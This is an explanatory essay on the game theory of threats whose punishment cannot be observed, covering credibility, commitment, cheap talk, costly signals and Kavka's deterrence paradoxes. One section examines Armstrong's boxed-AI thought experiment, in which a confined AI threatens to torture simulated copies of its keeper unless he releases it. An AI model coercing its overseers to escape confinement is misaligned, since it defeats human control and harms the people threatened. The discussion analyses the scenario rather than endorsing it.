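# Unverifiable threats and whether an agent would carry them out

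## Threats, credibility and the problem of follow-through

An unverifiable threat promises a punishment that only the threatener could observe. Typically, an agent demands something, says that it would consider a refusal extremely bad, and announces that it will respond to one with a terrible punishment in a place nobody else can inspect. Game theorists have studied threats since the 1950s, though mostly threats whose execution everyone can see, and philosophers came to the subject through nuclear deterrence. Any threat raises the question of why the threatener would use resources to punish once the demand has failed, and the question is more pressing when nobody else would see the punishment.

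The threatener makes a threat to demand compliance from another agent, the target, which either complies or refuses. Follow-through means carrying out the threatened punishment after a refusal. A punishment is unseen if neither the target nor anyone who later deals with the threatener can observe whether it took place. A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect follow-through, regardless of how frightening the threat is.

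### Threats, warnings and promises

The economist Schelling (1960) gave the usual definition of a threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The threatener says that if the target behaves in a certain way, it will do something that it would then plainly prefer not to do. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning rather than a threat, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, since most landowners would prefer not to shoot. A warning gives the target true information about the speaker's incentives, and both sides can gain from it.

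Ordinary speech doesn't follow Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A commenter on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagines someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. Most people would call that extortion, but by Schelling's definition it is a warning, because the speaker would prefer to blow up the car. Another forum post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, follows Schelling in counting something as a true threat only if carrying it out would leave the extorter worse off than letting the matter drop. In the typical case above, an agent that explains its threat by how much it hates refusal invites the target to hear a warning, as if the agent would simply want to punish. Whether it would want to depends on what it values about punishing, which can't be inferred from its hatred of refusal alone.

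Schelling admitted that promises are harder to define. He first tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes, then preferred to define it as one that the other party controls and can either enforce or release. A threat usually needs a promise attached, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does gains nothing by complying. In Schelling's example, authorities who want a spy to come forward must offer him immunity as well as pursue him relentlessly, since otherwise he gains nothing by surrendering.

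### Whose disutility?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and, among gambles, the one with the highest probability-weighted average. Disutility is how bad an outcome is according to a particular agent's utility function. Because the numbers are assigned to outcomes rather than feelings, a punishment can cause its target great disutility without the target ever learning of it, for instance if it falls on distant people the target cares about.

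The phrase "threatened disutility" conflates the claim that refusal would be terrible for the threatener with the claim that the punishment would be terrible for the target, or for others the target cares about. If the target believes the second claim and expects follow-through, it has a reason to comply. The first claim gives the threatener a reason to want compliance, and so to make threats and perhaps put a lot of resources into making them convincing. But it gives the threatener no reason to punish after a refusal, because the punishment doesn't undo the refusal.

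Schelling argued that a threat can work regardless of which party it would hurt more. He was disagreeing with R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose well-known game theory textbook characterised threats by the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." If I threaten to blow my brains out over your new suit unless you hand me the last slice of toast, what matters is whether you know I have arranged to have no choice. Schelling also quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, hereditary bards who escorted treasure through dangerous country. When robbers approached, a bard would announce that he was going to gash his own limbs and, if that failed, stab himself in the heart. The robbers generally gave way.

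### A worked example

Suppose the outcomes have the following values.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 10 | -10 |
| Target refuses, no punishment | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, punishment | -4 | -50 |

The target moves first. If it refuses, the threatener chooses whether to punish, and loses 4 if it does. The players have the standard preferences for extortion, which *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* also uses. The threatener likes successful extortion best and follow-through least, while the target would most like nothing to happen and would rather give in than be punished.

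Backward induction solves such a game by starting at the last decision and working back to the first. The last decision is the threatener's, after a refusal. Punishing yields -4 and not punishing yields 0, so it does not punish. The target can predict this, so it compares -10 for compliance with 0 for refusal, and refuses. The threat therefore has no effect, and the outcome is (0, 0).

In a second candidate solution, the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the target complies. Compliance is the target's best reply to the plan, since -10 beats -50. The threatener loses nothing by planning to punish, because the target complies and the plan is never carried out. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threatener would drop the plan if the target refused. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard to exclude such cases.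 An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's strategy is still a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Punishing is not the threatener's best reply after a refusal, so only the (0, 0) outcome meets this standard.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, analyse a game of the same kind. One player would get a payoff of 3 if the other gave in to a threat. If the other player moves first and stands firm, the threatener gets 2 by acquiescing or 0 by punishing, so it acquiesces.

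Making refusal worse for the threatener does not make follow-through pay. Subtracting a million from its payoff in both refusal rows makes refusal without punishment worth -1,000,000 and refusal with punishment worth -1,000,004. Refusal is now a catastrophe for the threatener, but after a refusal it still does better by 4 if it leaves the target alone. Follow-through pays only if punishing after a refusal is worth more to the threatener than not punishing, and lowering both payoffs equally does not change the difference between them.

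Backward induction assumes that the target knows the threatener's payoffs and knows that it has not tied its own hands. A real target will usually be unsure of both, so it needs a probability. Let *p* be the target's credence (its degree of belief) that a refusal will lead to punishment. Refusal then has an expected value of -50*p*, against a certain -10 for compliance. Compliance is better when

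50*p* > 10, that is, when *p* > 10/50 = 0.2.

This threshold is the break-even credence. At *p* = 0.1 the target loses 5 on average by refusing, so refusing is better, but at *p* = 0.3 it loses 15, so complying is better. In general, the threshold is the loss from complying divided by the loss from the punishment, both measured from the outcome in which nothing happens. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, the target loses 1,000 by giving in and 10,000 if the threatener follows through, so the threshold is 0.1. The threshold falls as the threatened harm grows, and is close to zero when the harm is vast.

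The same calculation can include the threatener's implied promise not to punish a target that complies. Suppose the target assigns probability *r* to being punished even if it complies, with the same loss of 50. Compliance is then worth -10 - 50*r* and refusal -50*p*, so compliance is better only if *p* - *r* exceeds 0.2. A threatener that is very likely to punish refusal therefore gives the target no reason to comply if it seems nearly as likely to punish compliance.

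### Costly threats without commitment

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows that, under certain assumptions, a longer interaction does not make the threat work, even though the threatener can keep making demands and the target might eventually tire. In the model, the threatener cannot commit to punishing a target who refuses to pay or to sparing one who pays, and it can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would leave the threatener at all worse off, the threat extracts no money.

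*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, gives the reasoning for a model of this type. In each period the victim chooses a payment, and then the threatener decides whether to execute the threat, which ends the game and gives the threatener a benefit *b*. Here *b* is assumed to be negative, as in the example above, where it is -4. The threatener can get paid only if the victim expects it to execute the threat after a missed payment. But once the victim misses a payment, executing the threat yields a loss, while doing nothing yields zero at worst. The threatener therefore does nothing, and the victim, who foresees this, never has a reason to pay.

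A threatener that would enjoy the harm can do better, but only if the game has no fixed end. Schelling would call its threat a warning. If there is a known last period, it would carry out the threat then whatever it had been paid, so the victim won't pay in that period. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the threatener acts at once. With an infinite horizon, a stream of payments can keep it from acting, because it expects another payment if it waits. If δ is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present, the slides show equilibria with a payment per period anywhere between (1 - δ)*b* and (1 - δ)*v*, where *v* is the victim's loss from execution. For δ = 0.9, *b* = 4 and *v* = 50, the payment is between 0.4 and 5 each period.

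The result for costly threats is strong, but it depends on its assumptions. It assumes that the threat works only once and that no other victims are watching, so punishing today cannot make a later threat more believable. Repeated play and reputation can alter the result when somebody is watching. Divisible threats can also alter it. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) still assumes that the aggressor cannot commit, but lets the aggressor take a step that leads to war with some small probability, like shooting over the victim's head. An aggressor with that option can sometimes extract a steady stream of payments even though war would hurt both sides. However, the victim must see the risky step in order to respond to it.

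### Commitment, and models that take it for granted

The threatener lacks a commitment, an arrangement made beforehand that removes or penalises the option of not punishing. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat either before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind itself, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The threatener might contract with a third party, hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on punishing, or stake its reputation.

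Even a partial binding can work if it is strong enough. Suppose letting a refusal go carries a penalty *f*, so that it is worth -*f* to the threatener instead of 0, while punishing is worth -4. If *f* is greater than 4, the threatener will follow through, and the target, seeing this, will comply. A penalty of 3 has no effect, because the threatener would still rather accept it than punish.

Binding oneself is also risky, because the target may be stubborn or misread the situation. If the target complies with probability *q*, a fully bound threatener expects 10*q* - 4(1 - *q*), which is better than making no threat only when *q* is above 4/14, or about 0.29. A threatener that thinks compliance is less likely than that should not bind itself.

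The target also has to know about the arrangement. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) proves a related result for contracts. In its model, government agencies differ in how heavy a penalty they would face for failing to pay a supplier as promised, and suppliers cannot observe the difference. When the penalty compensates no one, every agency ends up contracting on the terms that the agency with the mildest penalty would offer if suppliers could see its position, so an agency gains nothing from facing a heavier penalty that stays hidden. The theorem covers promises of payment and does not automatically extend further, but threats face a similar obstacle. Reputation is the device that depends most on what others can observe. Schelling pointed out that pledging it requires both the initial position and the final outcome to be public, so it cannot be used when the outcome is inherently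 unobservable.

Many formal models skip the problem by assuming follow-through. Harrenstein and his co-authors treat commitments as "absolutely binding" and acknowledge that this is an idealisation, to be studied before the harder general case. The large economic literature on leadership games also assumes that the leader fixes a strategy and the followers respond to it as settled. Under this assumption, the example above ends at (10, -10) instead of (0, 0). The simplification is reasonable for studying what a bound agent could extort, but it can't show whether a threatener would really punish when nobody can observe it, because it assumes that the threatener would.

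### Power, will and execution

A target facing an unverifiable threat can doubt the threatener's power, will or execution. The threatener may lack the means to inflict the punishment, may have the means but decline to use them after a refusal, or may try and fail. Execution is also in doubt because a bluffer (a threatener that would not punish) can always report a punishment that never happened.

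A threatener's claimed utility function, which is what it says it values rather than what it does value, bears on its will to carry out a threat. Schelling listed several ways to fake the relevant part. A threatener can pretend that punishing would do it little harm, or pretend to hold that belief mistakenly. It can also feign a thirst for revenge, though he suspected that truly vengeful people can do this most easily. Honest threateners have a problem too, because some facts about an agent's preferences are very hard to convey even when the agent badly wants to convey them. Schelling asks how a prisoner under torture who does not know the secret could persuade his captors of that. Because of this difficulty, he gave more weight to moves than to talk, since a move can visibly leave the agent worse off.

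The target should compare the break-even credence with the combined probability that the threatener has the power to punish, is willing to, and succeeds. A target might assign 0.9 to the threatener's power, 0.25 to its will given that power, and 0.8 to successful execution given both. The product is 0.18, just under the break-even credence of 0.2, so the target should refuse. Refusing would give the target some evidence about these probabilities only if it could see whether the punishment was carried out.

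## What the target cannot check

Some of a target's doubts about a threatener's power, will and execution are harder to settle than others. The difficulty depends largely on when the target checks and whether someone else can see what it can't.

### Objects, times and observers

The target in the earlier example put the probability that the threatener both could and would follow through at 0.18. Power is often easier to prove than will, but if the threatener proved its power beyond doubt, the probability would rise only to 0.2, the break-even credence at which the target is indifferent. If it proved its will instead, the probability would rise to 0.72.

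Before choosing, the target of a threat can in principle inspect weapons, past conduct and contracts. It can't observe the threat being carried out, because that hasn't happened yet. This is true of every threat, but with an ordinary one, the target later finds out whether it was carried out. If a company refuses to pay criminals who have stolen its files, it learns whether they publish the files too late to change its decision. Other companies also find out, and the criminals know they will.

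| In doubt | What could settle it before the choice | What could settle it after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Inspection or a demonstration | A visible punishment |
| Preferences | Past conduct, costly moves, binding arrangements | Whether a visible punishment follows |
| Execution | Nothing | A witness, if there is one |

When the punishment is unseen, the right-hand column gives the target nothing.

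Contract theorists call a fact observable if the parties to a deal can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider who enforces the deal, such as a court. A homeowner may see that a builder did careless work but be unable to prove it to a judge. An enforceable contract can depend only on verifiable facts.

Who needs to know whether the threatener punished a refusal depends on how it committed to the threat. If it staked its reputation, later targets need to find out what it did. If it signed a contract to pay a penalty for failing to punish, an enforcer must be able to establish whether it punished, but the target needs to see only the contract. A punishment hidden from the target could therefore still be enforceable if a trusted auditor could enter the place where it happens. If only the threatener can enter, the auditor has no evidence to use.

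The auditor must also stay honest after the target refuses. Suppose the contract requires the threatener to pay the auditor 6 if it does not punish the target. Punishing costs the threatener 4, so it would rather punish than pay. But both would do better if the threatener secretly paid the auditor 3 to certify a punishment that never took place. The threatener would save 1, and the auditor would gain 3 instead of nothing. The target can't rule this out unless it can check for itself whether the punishment happened.

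### The boxed AI and its copies

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a thought experiment in which the target can check almost nothing. An AI confined to a computer can only exchange text with its keeper, Dave. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put the copies in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and torture them only if they refuse to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

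Dave can check very little about the AI's power. Some commenters on the thought experiment doubted that an AI could learn enough through a text terminal to copy a person, and one compared this to fitting a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Others argued that the threat is evidence against the power the AI claims. An AI that could run millions of faithful copies of Dave could rehearse the conversation on them until it found words that persuaded him, or might find another way out, so it would have little need for threats.

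The AI's willingness to torture is no easier to establish. If Dave is likely to give in, the AI can make the threat without expecting to carry it out. One commenter concluded that even an AI with moral constraints against torture might make the threat because it expected the threat to work. Dave therefore learns little from the threat about what the AI would do if he refused. If Dave is known to wipe any machine that threatens him, he also has reason to doubt that the AI can simulate him, since an AI that could would have foreseen being wiped and kept quiet.

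Changing when the torture is supposed to happen does not help Dave check the threat before he chooses. One commenter pointed out that the AI could claim to have already tortured or spared the copies, depending on what its simulation showed Dave would do, so switching it off would prevent nothing. Another suggested that the AI might promise to torture the real Dave if it ever escaped by other means. He would notice that punishment, but only long after he had made his choice.

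Each tortured copy would know what was happening to it, but no copy could tell the Dave outside. The AI exploits this with its final question, which makes Dave unsure whether he is the original or a copy. One commenter replied that a copy can't release the AI anyway, so Dave's choice matters only if he is the original, whom the AI can't torture. But in the story a copy that refuses suffers for it, so Dave is still in danger if he is a copy. How much weight to give the vast number of copies is a separate problem.

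### Claims about preferences

The AI's statements to Dave about its intentions are cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term for costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. In the paper's example, a firm must put Sally in a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows her ability. Suppose she would enjoy the demanding job only if she were able. Then she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able in either case, so the firm learns nothing from her answer.

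Threats resemble the second case. Suppose the threatener is either a bluffer or a committed type, who would punish a refusal whether or not anyone could see it. Both types want the target to comply, so both want it to believe the threatener is committed. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the theory, gives the general result that if every type of speaker ranks the listener's actions in the same order, the listener takes the same action in equilibrium whatever the speaker says. Suppose one threatener in ten is committed. If saying "I cannot bear refusal" were enough to win compliance, every bluffer would say it, so the target's credence would stay at 0.1, below the break-even credence of 0.2, and it would refuse.

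Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for whether to believe a statement of intent. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to do what it said. If you tell a friend who wants to eat with you, "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", your statement passes both tests. The threat "I will punish you if you refuse" fails both, because a bluffer also wants the target to believe it, and if the target refuses anyway, the threatener still has no reason to punish.

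Cheap talk can carry some information when interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. In a standard version of the model, the number *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to match *t*, the sender wants an action of *t* + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its ideal. The sender can't credibly report *t* exactly, because it would exaggerate, but it may be able to say truthfully whether *t* is "low" or "high".

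If *c* is the boundary between the two messages, the receiver chooses *c*/2, the middle of the lower range, on hearing "low" and (1 + *c*)/2, the middle of the upper range, on hearing "high". A sender whose number is exactly *c* must be indifferent between these actions, so its ideal action, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between them, at (1 + 2*c*)/4. This gives *c* = 1/2 - 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the "low" range disappears and the messages convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the original general proof, but confirmed the theorem.

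Unverifiable claims can be even partly honest only if the sender does not want to exaggerate too far. A threatener usually does, because it wants the target to be as certain of punishment as possible. A second audience may restrain it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that the presence of one audience can either help or undermine a speaker's credibility with another. A threatener that presents itself as merciless in public may scare off trading partners as well as targets. It avoids this risk if it makes the threat in private.

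People don't exploit cheap talk as ruthlessly as the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers, and infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. A human's threat may therefore be some evidence that they would carry it out, but the experiment is weak support for believing an unfamiliar agent with a lot to gain from lying.

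An agent can claim an extreme utility function as easily as a mild one. Utility has no natural unit, and multiplying every number in an agent's utility function by a million leaves all its choices the same. "Refusal is a billion times worse for me than losing a dollar" is therefore meaningful only as a claim about trade-offs, for instance that the agent would pay up to a dollar to reduce the probability of refusal by one in a billion. The target can look for such behaviour, but the statement alone is no evidence of it.

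### Bargaining with a liar

An agent gains most from lying about its preferences when the other party has agreed to take them into account. In the forum post *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong considers two players, X and Y, who have agreed on a bargaining solution, a rule that selects an outcome based on both players' utility functions and the outcome if talks fail (the disagreement point). X is honest, while Y knows X's utility function and can lie about its own. Armstrong calls an outcome admissible if the rule would select it for some utility function that Y could claim. Y can then obtain whichever admissible outcome it likes best by claiming the corresponding utility function.

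Suppose two players, X and Y, must divide 100 coins, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If both value coins at face value and say so, each gets 50. Now suppose Y claims that any share below 90 would be far worse for it than no deal, and that coins beyond 90 add nothing. Y must then get at least 90, and giving it more would only reduce X's gain, so the split is 90 to 10. Y gains 40 coins by claiming to strongly dislike outcomes it would in fact have accepted.

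Fixing the disagreement point objectively doesn't change much, since Y still chooses among the outcomes admissible given that point. Armstrong found one kind of rule that resists lying, the random dictator rule, which picks one player by lottery and lets that player decide everything. Y can then do no better than ask for what it really wants, but such rules give up most of the gains from trade. Armstrong tentatively concludes that the more a bargaining rule allows for mutual gain, the more a liar can exploit it. His proposed remedies include inspecting the other player's code or history, hiding one's own utility function, and dealing with many partners at once, so that a single lie can't be tailored to all of them.

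Economists use the term "distortion games" for cases where both sides lie about their preferences. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, reviews earlier results in which the players could claim only risk-averse utility functions. The Nash solution favours the less risk-averse player, so both claim to be as tolerant of risk as the rules permit. With a single good to divide, each gets half.

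Gómez removes the restriction and finds many equilibria. In his numerical example, the more risk-averse player would get a third of the goods if both reported honestly. If the players can claim only risk-averse functions, lying raises that player's share to a half. If they can claim any function, its share can be anywhere from a quarter to a half, and a player that can credibly commit to its claim first can choose among these divisions. If both claim too much, a coin toss decides who gets everything. When both players lie, each therefore limits what the other can get.

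Neither model requires the target of a threat to accept a claimed utility function. Armstrong's result depends on X having adopted a rule that takes reports at face value, and shows how much X can lose by doing so. A liar gains nothing by making unsupported claims to a target that ignores them, but that target may also misjudge a threatener that is telling the truth.

Claims would be more informative if the threatener had to act in line with them. *Persuading a Credible Agent* (Gan, Ghosh and Teh, 2024) compares agents that can claim any type and then act freely with agents that must act as the type they claimed. If a threatener of the second kind falsely claimed to be vengeful, it would have to punish a refusal, so the lie would work as a commitment. Gan and colleagues suggest that reputation, the law or a psychological aversion to inconsistency might hold an agent to its claim, but only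 the aversion applies when no one can see whether the agent punishes.

### Paying to be believed

The standard alternative to cheap talk is a costly signal. In the economist Michael Spence's classic model, education separates able workers from less able ones because able workers find it easier to acquire. The signal depends on this difference in cost between types. Sobel's survey states this as the single-crossing condition, which requires that if one type is willing to send a stronger signal in return for a better response, every higher type is strictly willing to do so.

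Destroying money does not meet this condition well in the running example. Compliance is worth 10 to either kind of threatener. A bluffer gets 0 after a refusal, so it gains 10 by persuading the target. A threatener that has bound itself to punish gets -4 after a refusal, so it gains 14. Publicly destroying 12 would therefore separate them, because no bluffer would give up 12 to gain 10. But the bound threatener would end up with 10 - 12 = -2, which is better than being refused but worse than making no demand. Any sacrifice large enough to deter bluffers has this problem, because it must be more than the 10 that compliance is worth.

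The problem gets worse if the threatener would enjoy punishing. Suppose punishing a refusal is worth 2 to it. It then gains only 8 from compliance, so it isn't willing to sacrifice as much as a bluffer is. In this example, a large sacrifice shows how much the threatener wants compliance, not whether it is willing to punish.

A threatener could send a better signal by arranging to be penalized later if, and only if, it doesn't follow through. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this tying hands. They study the reverse of a threat, which is how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One typical way to tie hands is to make a public pledge that domestic and foreign audiences could hold the government to. A pledge to punish distinguishes committed threateners from bluffers only if others can see whether the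 punishment happens, since otherwise a bluffer can make the pledge without risk.

Delay also makes a threat harder to verify. Patell and Guest point out that a signal sent today may be weak evidence of how a state would act once it had far more power, and that its preferences may change as its leaders do. Similarly, even if a threatener proves today that it sincerely intends to punish in the distant future, the agent that eventually has to spend the resources may want something else.

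### Carrying out part of the threat

A threatener can also inflict some of the harm in advance. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She demands $1,000. If the button can work in stages, she might first destroy $500 of his money at a cost of $25. Bob would then know that the button works and that Alice will pay something to harm him. The demonstration also slightly weakens the threat, because Bob has only $9,500 left to lose, which raises his break-even credence from 0.1 to about 0.105.

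When Alice destroys $500 in front of Bob in the first stage, she may still win $1,000 from him, but by the last stage he has made his final refusal and she has nothing left to win. A reputational type, which punishes only when someone who matters to it can see, would carry out the first stage and skip the hidden remainder. So partial execution proves only that Alice can do harm and is willing to do it in public.

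The method also requires that the target can see some part of the threat being carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that it fails if the threat can be carried out only in the distant future. The boxed AI has a similar difficulty. It could print a transcript of a copy begging for mercy, but it could have written that transcript without running a copy.

### Handing over the decision

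Delegation avoids the threatener's change of heart by giving the decision to someone else. If the target sees the handover and knows that the threatener can't reverse it, the delegate's preferences matter instead of the threatener's. But after a refusal, the delegate faces the same choice about whether to use resources for a punishment nobody can see. If its pay depends on punishing, somebody has to check that it did. Delegation to a person or firm may therefore only shift the problem from the threatener to the delegate.

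An automatic device needs no pay, but the target has to check that it works and has no hidden off switch. The threatener has a good reason to install such a switch, because a device that only looks irrevocable wins the same compliance and lets the threatener avoid punishing the target if it refuses. Seeing the device built would help the target only if the target could also be sure that nobody altered the device later.

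### Showing the source code

A software agent cannot prove its intentions just by letting the target read its program, because the program text is another message that could be false. A commenter on the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* objects that an agent sent another's source code as proof of its values would have no reason to believe it, because "Any source code could be faked."

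The target could run the program it has received and compare its answers with the threatener's. Agreement on every question would be weak evidence that the program is genuine, because the two could differ only in what they do after a refusal when nobody is watching, the one case the target can't test. Even if the program is genuine, the threatener may replace it later, or another program may control the resources needed for punishment. The target may also fail to understand the program, especially if a more capable threatener has hidden a flaw in it.

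Commenters on the same post describe a case where faking is much harder. An agent that builds another inside a test environment it controls can see the new agent's workings in detail. Two agents that distrust each other could build a joint successor in a place both monitor, and gradually transfer their resources to it. This suits cooperation, where both sides want the proof to succeed, but a target has little reason to help build an agent that will reliably punish it.

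The target may not want to check. A commenter discussing the boxed AI asked why anyone would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't commit. Someone replied that the AI might already have committed to punishing those who refuse to inspect its code. But the target would need a reason to believe in that earlier commitment, and it can't get one from code it hasn't read.

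Even if these problems were solved and each agent could read the other perfectly, it would be unclear who benefits. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds two plausible outcomes. The threatener may make no threat because it sees that the target won't give in, or the target may comply because it sees that the threatener is committed. An agent can even benefit from being readable, since its commitment can influence the other agent only if that agent can see it.

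### When a lack of proof is evidence

The target can also learn something when the threatener doesn't try to prove its claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models, first developed by economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. The main result of these models is known as unravelling.

Suppose threateners come in three equally common types, which would follow through with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each can prove its type for free, and each demands the most the target would pay, which is 50 times the probability the target assigns to the threat being carried out. If everybody stays silent, the average probability is 0.5 and the payment is 25. The first type can get 45 by proving itself, so it does. A silent threatener must now be one of the other two types, whose average is 0.3, so it gets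 15. The middle type can get 25 with proof, so it does the same. Only the last type stays silent, and the target, knowing this, pays no more than 5.

A threatener that could easily prove its power but offers no proof is probably bluffing. The boxed AI, for example, could store a prediction of Dave's next few replies in a file that he opens after giving them. If it can run faithful copies of him, its predictions should be very good. Refusing to try would count heavily against its claim, but success would prove only that it can predict him, not that it would torture anyone.

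The argument weakens when only some committed threateners can prove their commitment. Suppose the target's credence that it faces a committed threatener is 0.3, and that bluffers can't produce false proof. The target asks for proof and receives none. If half of committed threateners could and would have supplied it, the credence falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 0.18, and the target should refuse. If nine in ten could and would have, it falls to about 0.04. If none could have, it stays at 0.3. Nobody can prove that an unseen punishment took place, so the absence of such proof is not evidence of a bluff.

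A threatener can also be able to give proof but lose too much by doing so. If it has a secret weapon, revealing it may remove its advantage, because the target could then prepare a defence. Other threateners don't need proof. If the demand is fixed at 10 and the target's credence is already above 0.2, even a committed threatener gains nothing by proving more. A target that wants to learn something from a threatener's silence has to make clear that it will refuse without proof.

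Some facts are harder to prove than others, even when the threatener wants to prove them. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove how well she plays by performing but can't prove that she is unable to play better, since she might be holding back. A threatener can likewise prove its power by demonstrating it. But to prove its commitment, it must show that it is unable to relent, and showing that it has closed off some ways of relenting doesn't show that no others remain.

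Choosing an unseen punishment when a visible one was available also suggests that the threatener is bluffing. A committed threatener would normally prefer the visible punishment because it is easier to believe, whereas a bluffer would prefer the unseen one because nobody could catch it doing nothing. The inference is weaker if the threatener has another reason for secrecy, such as fear of the law or of retaliation, and it fails if the threatener can only inflict unseen punishments.

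## Whether it is rational to carry out a punishment nobody will see

A target has reason to fear an unseen punishment only if the threatener may be a committed type, someone willing to punish even when nobody will see it. There is a short argument that a rational agent with ordinary aims would never be this type.

1. Punishing costs the threatener something.
2. The threatener does not value the punishment for its own sake.
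3. Nobody whose behaviour matters to the threatener will see whether it punishes.
4. The target has already made its choice, and that choice does not depend on whether the threatener punishes.

If all this is true, punishing after a refusal is a waste, and a rational threatener won't do it. In the running example, the threatener would lose 4 and gain nothing. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 1999) describes carrying out a failed threat as "all cost and no gain".

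Some agents enjoy punishing, and some have an audience, but suppose this threatener has neither motive. The remaining premise is about the target's choice, which is already in the past when the threatener acts. That choice may still depend on what the threatener does, if the target accurately predicted the threatener's behavior when choosing. Similarly, when someone takes an umbrella because of a reliable forecast, their choice depends on whether it will rain that afternoon, although the rain doesn't cause the choice.

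### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Philosophers met this problem in nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation, N, whose only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack is to threaten retaliation. N is confident that the threat will work if it intends to retaliate, but fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. It also knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

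Kavka argues that N ought to form the intention to retaliate, since doing so would probably prevent a catastrophe and carries only a small risk of causing another. But an agent that is both rational and good can't form it. An agent that doesn't treat conclusive moral reasons as decisive isn't good, and one that does but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational. N could pledge to retaliate, but on Kavka's view a rational intention has to rest on reasons for doing the thing intended, and N has no adequate reason to retaliate, only excellent reasons to intend to.

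An ordinary extortionist has a reason not to punish because punishing would leave it worse off, rather than because of conscience, but it has the same trouble forming an intention to punish. If it knows that it will prefer a payoff of 0 to one of -4 once its target has refused, it can't rationally intend to choose -4.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) removes the moral complications. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it, and if you form the intention, you will be paid hours before the time to drink. By then you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention, however much you want the money.

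An agent in N's position might get around the difficulty by changing its own values. Strategists had already suggested handing control of the retaliation to vengeful people or automatic machines, and Kavka adds that the agent could hand it to its own future self. The agent would go through some kind of re-education, hoping to acquire values that would make it retaliate. Kavka thinks a good person might even have a duty to attempt this, which he presents as a paradox. If it worked, though, the agent would value punishing, so it would no longer be an exception to the argument against follow-through.

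Kavka concedes that few real situations are like N's, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. N needs a real intention to carry out its threat only because its rival is likely to find out if it has none. Without the spies and leaks, N could protect itself equally well by bluffing and would have no reason to want the intention. Most agents that threaten an unseen punishment can bluff in this way.

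### Gauthier's defence and his retraction

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. He reasoned that if forming the intention to retaliate maximises the agent's expected utility, then forming it is rational, and if the intention was rational, so is acting on it when the condition is met. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) presents this as a challenge to the central dogma that it is always rational to maximise one's expected utility.

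According to Finkelstein, this early account required the expected utility of threatening sincerely, including the loss from carrying out the threat if it fails, to exceed the expected utility of not threatening. A threatener deciding whether to bind itself faces the same calculation, so in the running example the threat meets this requirement if the probability of compliance is above about 0.29. On the 1984 account, a threatener whose demand is refused should then punish the refusal at a loss of 4, because punishing is part of a plan that was worth adopting.

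Many people prefer to say that making a threat can be rational even when carrying it out is not. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, discusses the strategic version of this view, in which threatening to use nuclear weapons is rational but using them would be irrational. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, considers the moral version, in which it may be right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it, though he warns that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical in this way. Finkelstein compares binding oneself in advance to taking a pill that changes one's behaviour. It may be rational to take a pill that will make you punish, but that doesn't show that punishing is rational.

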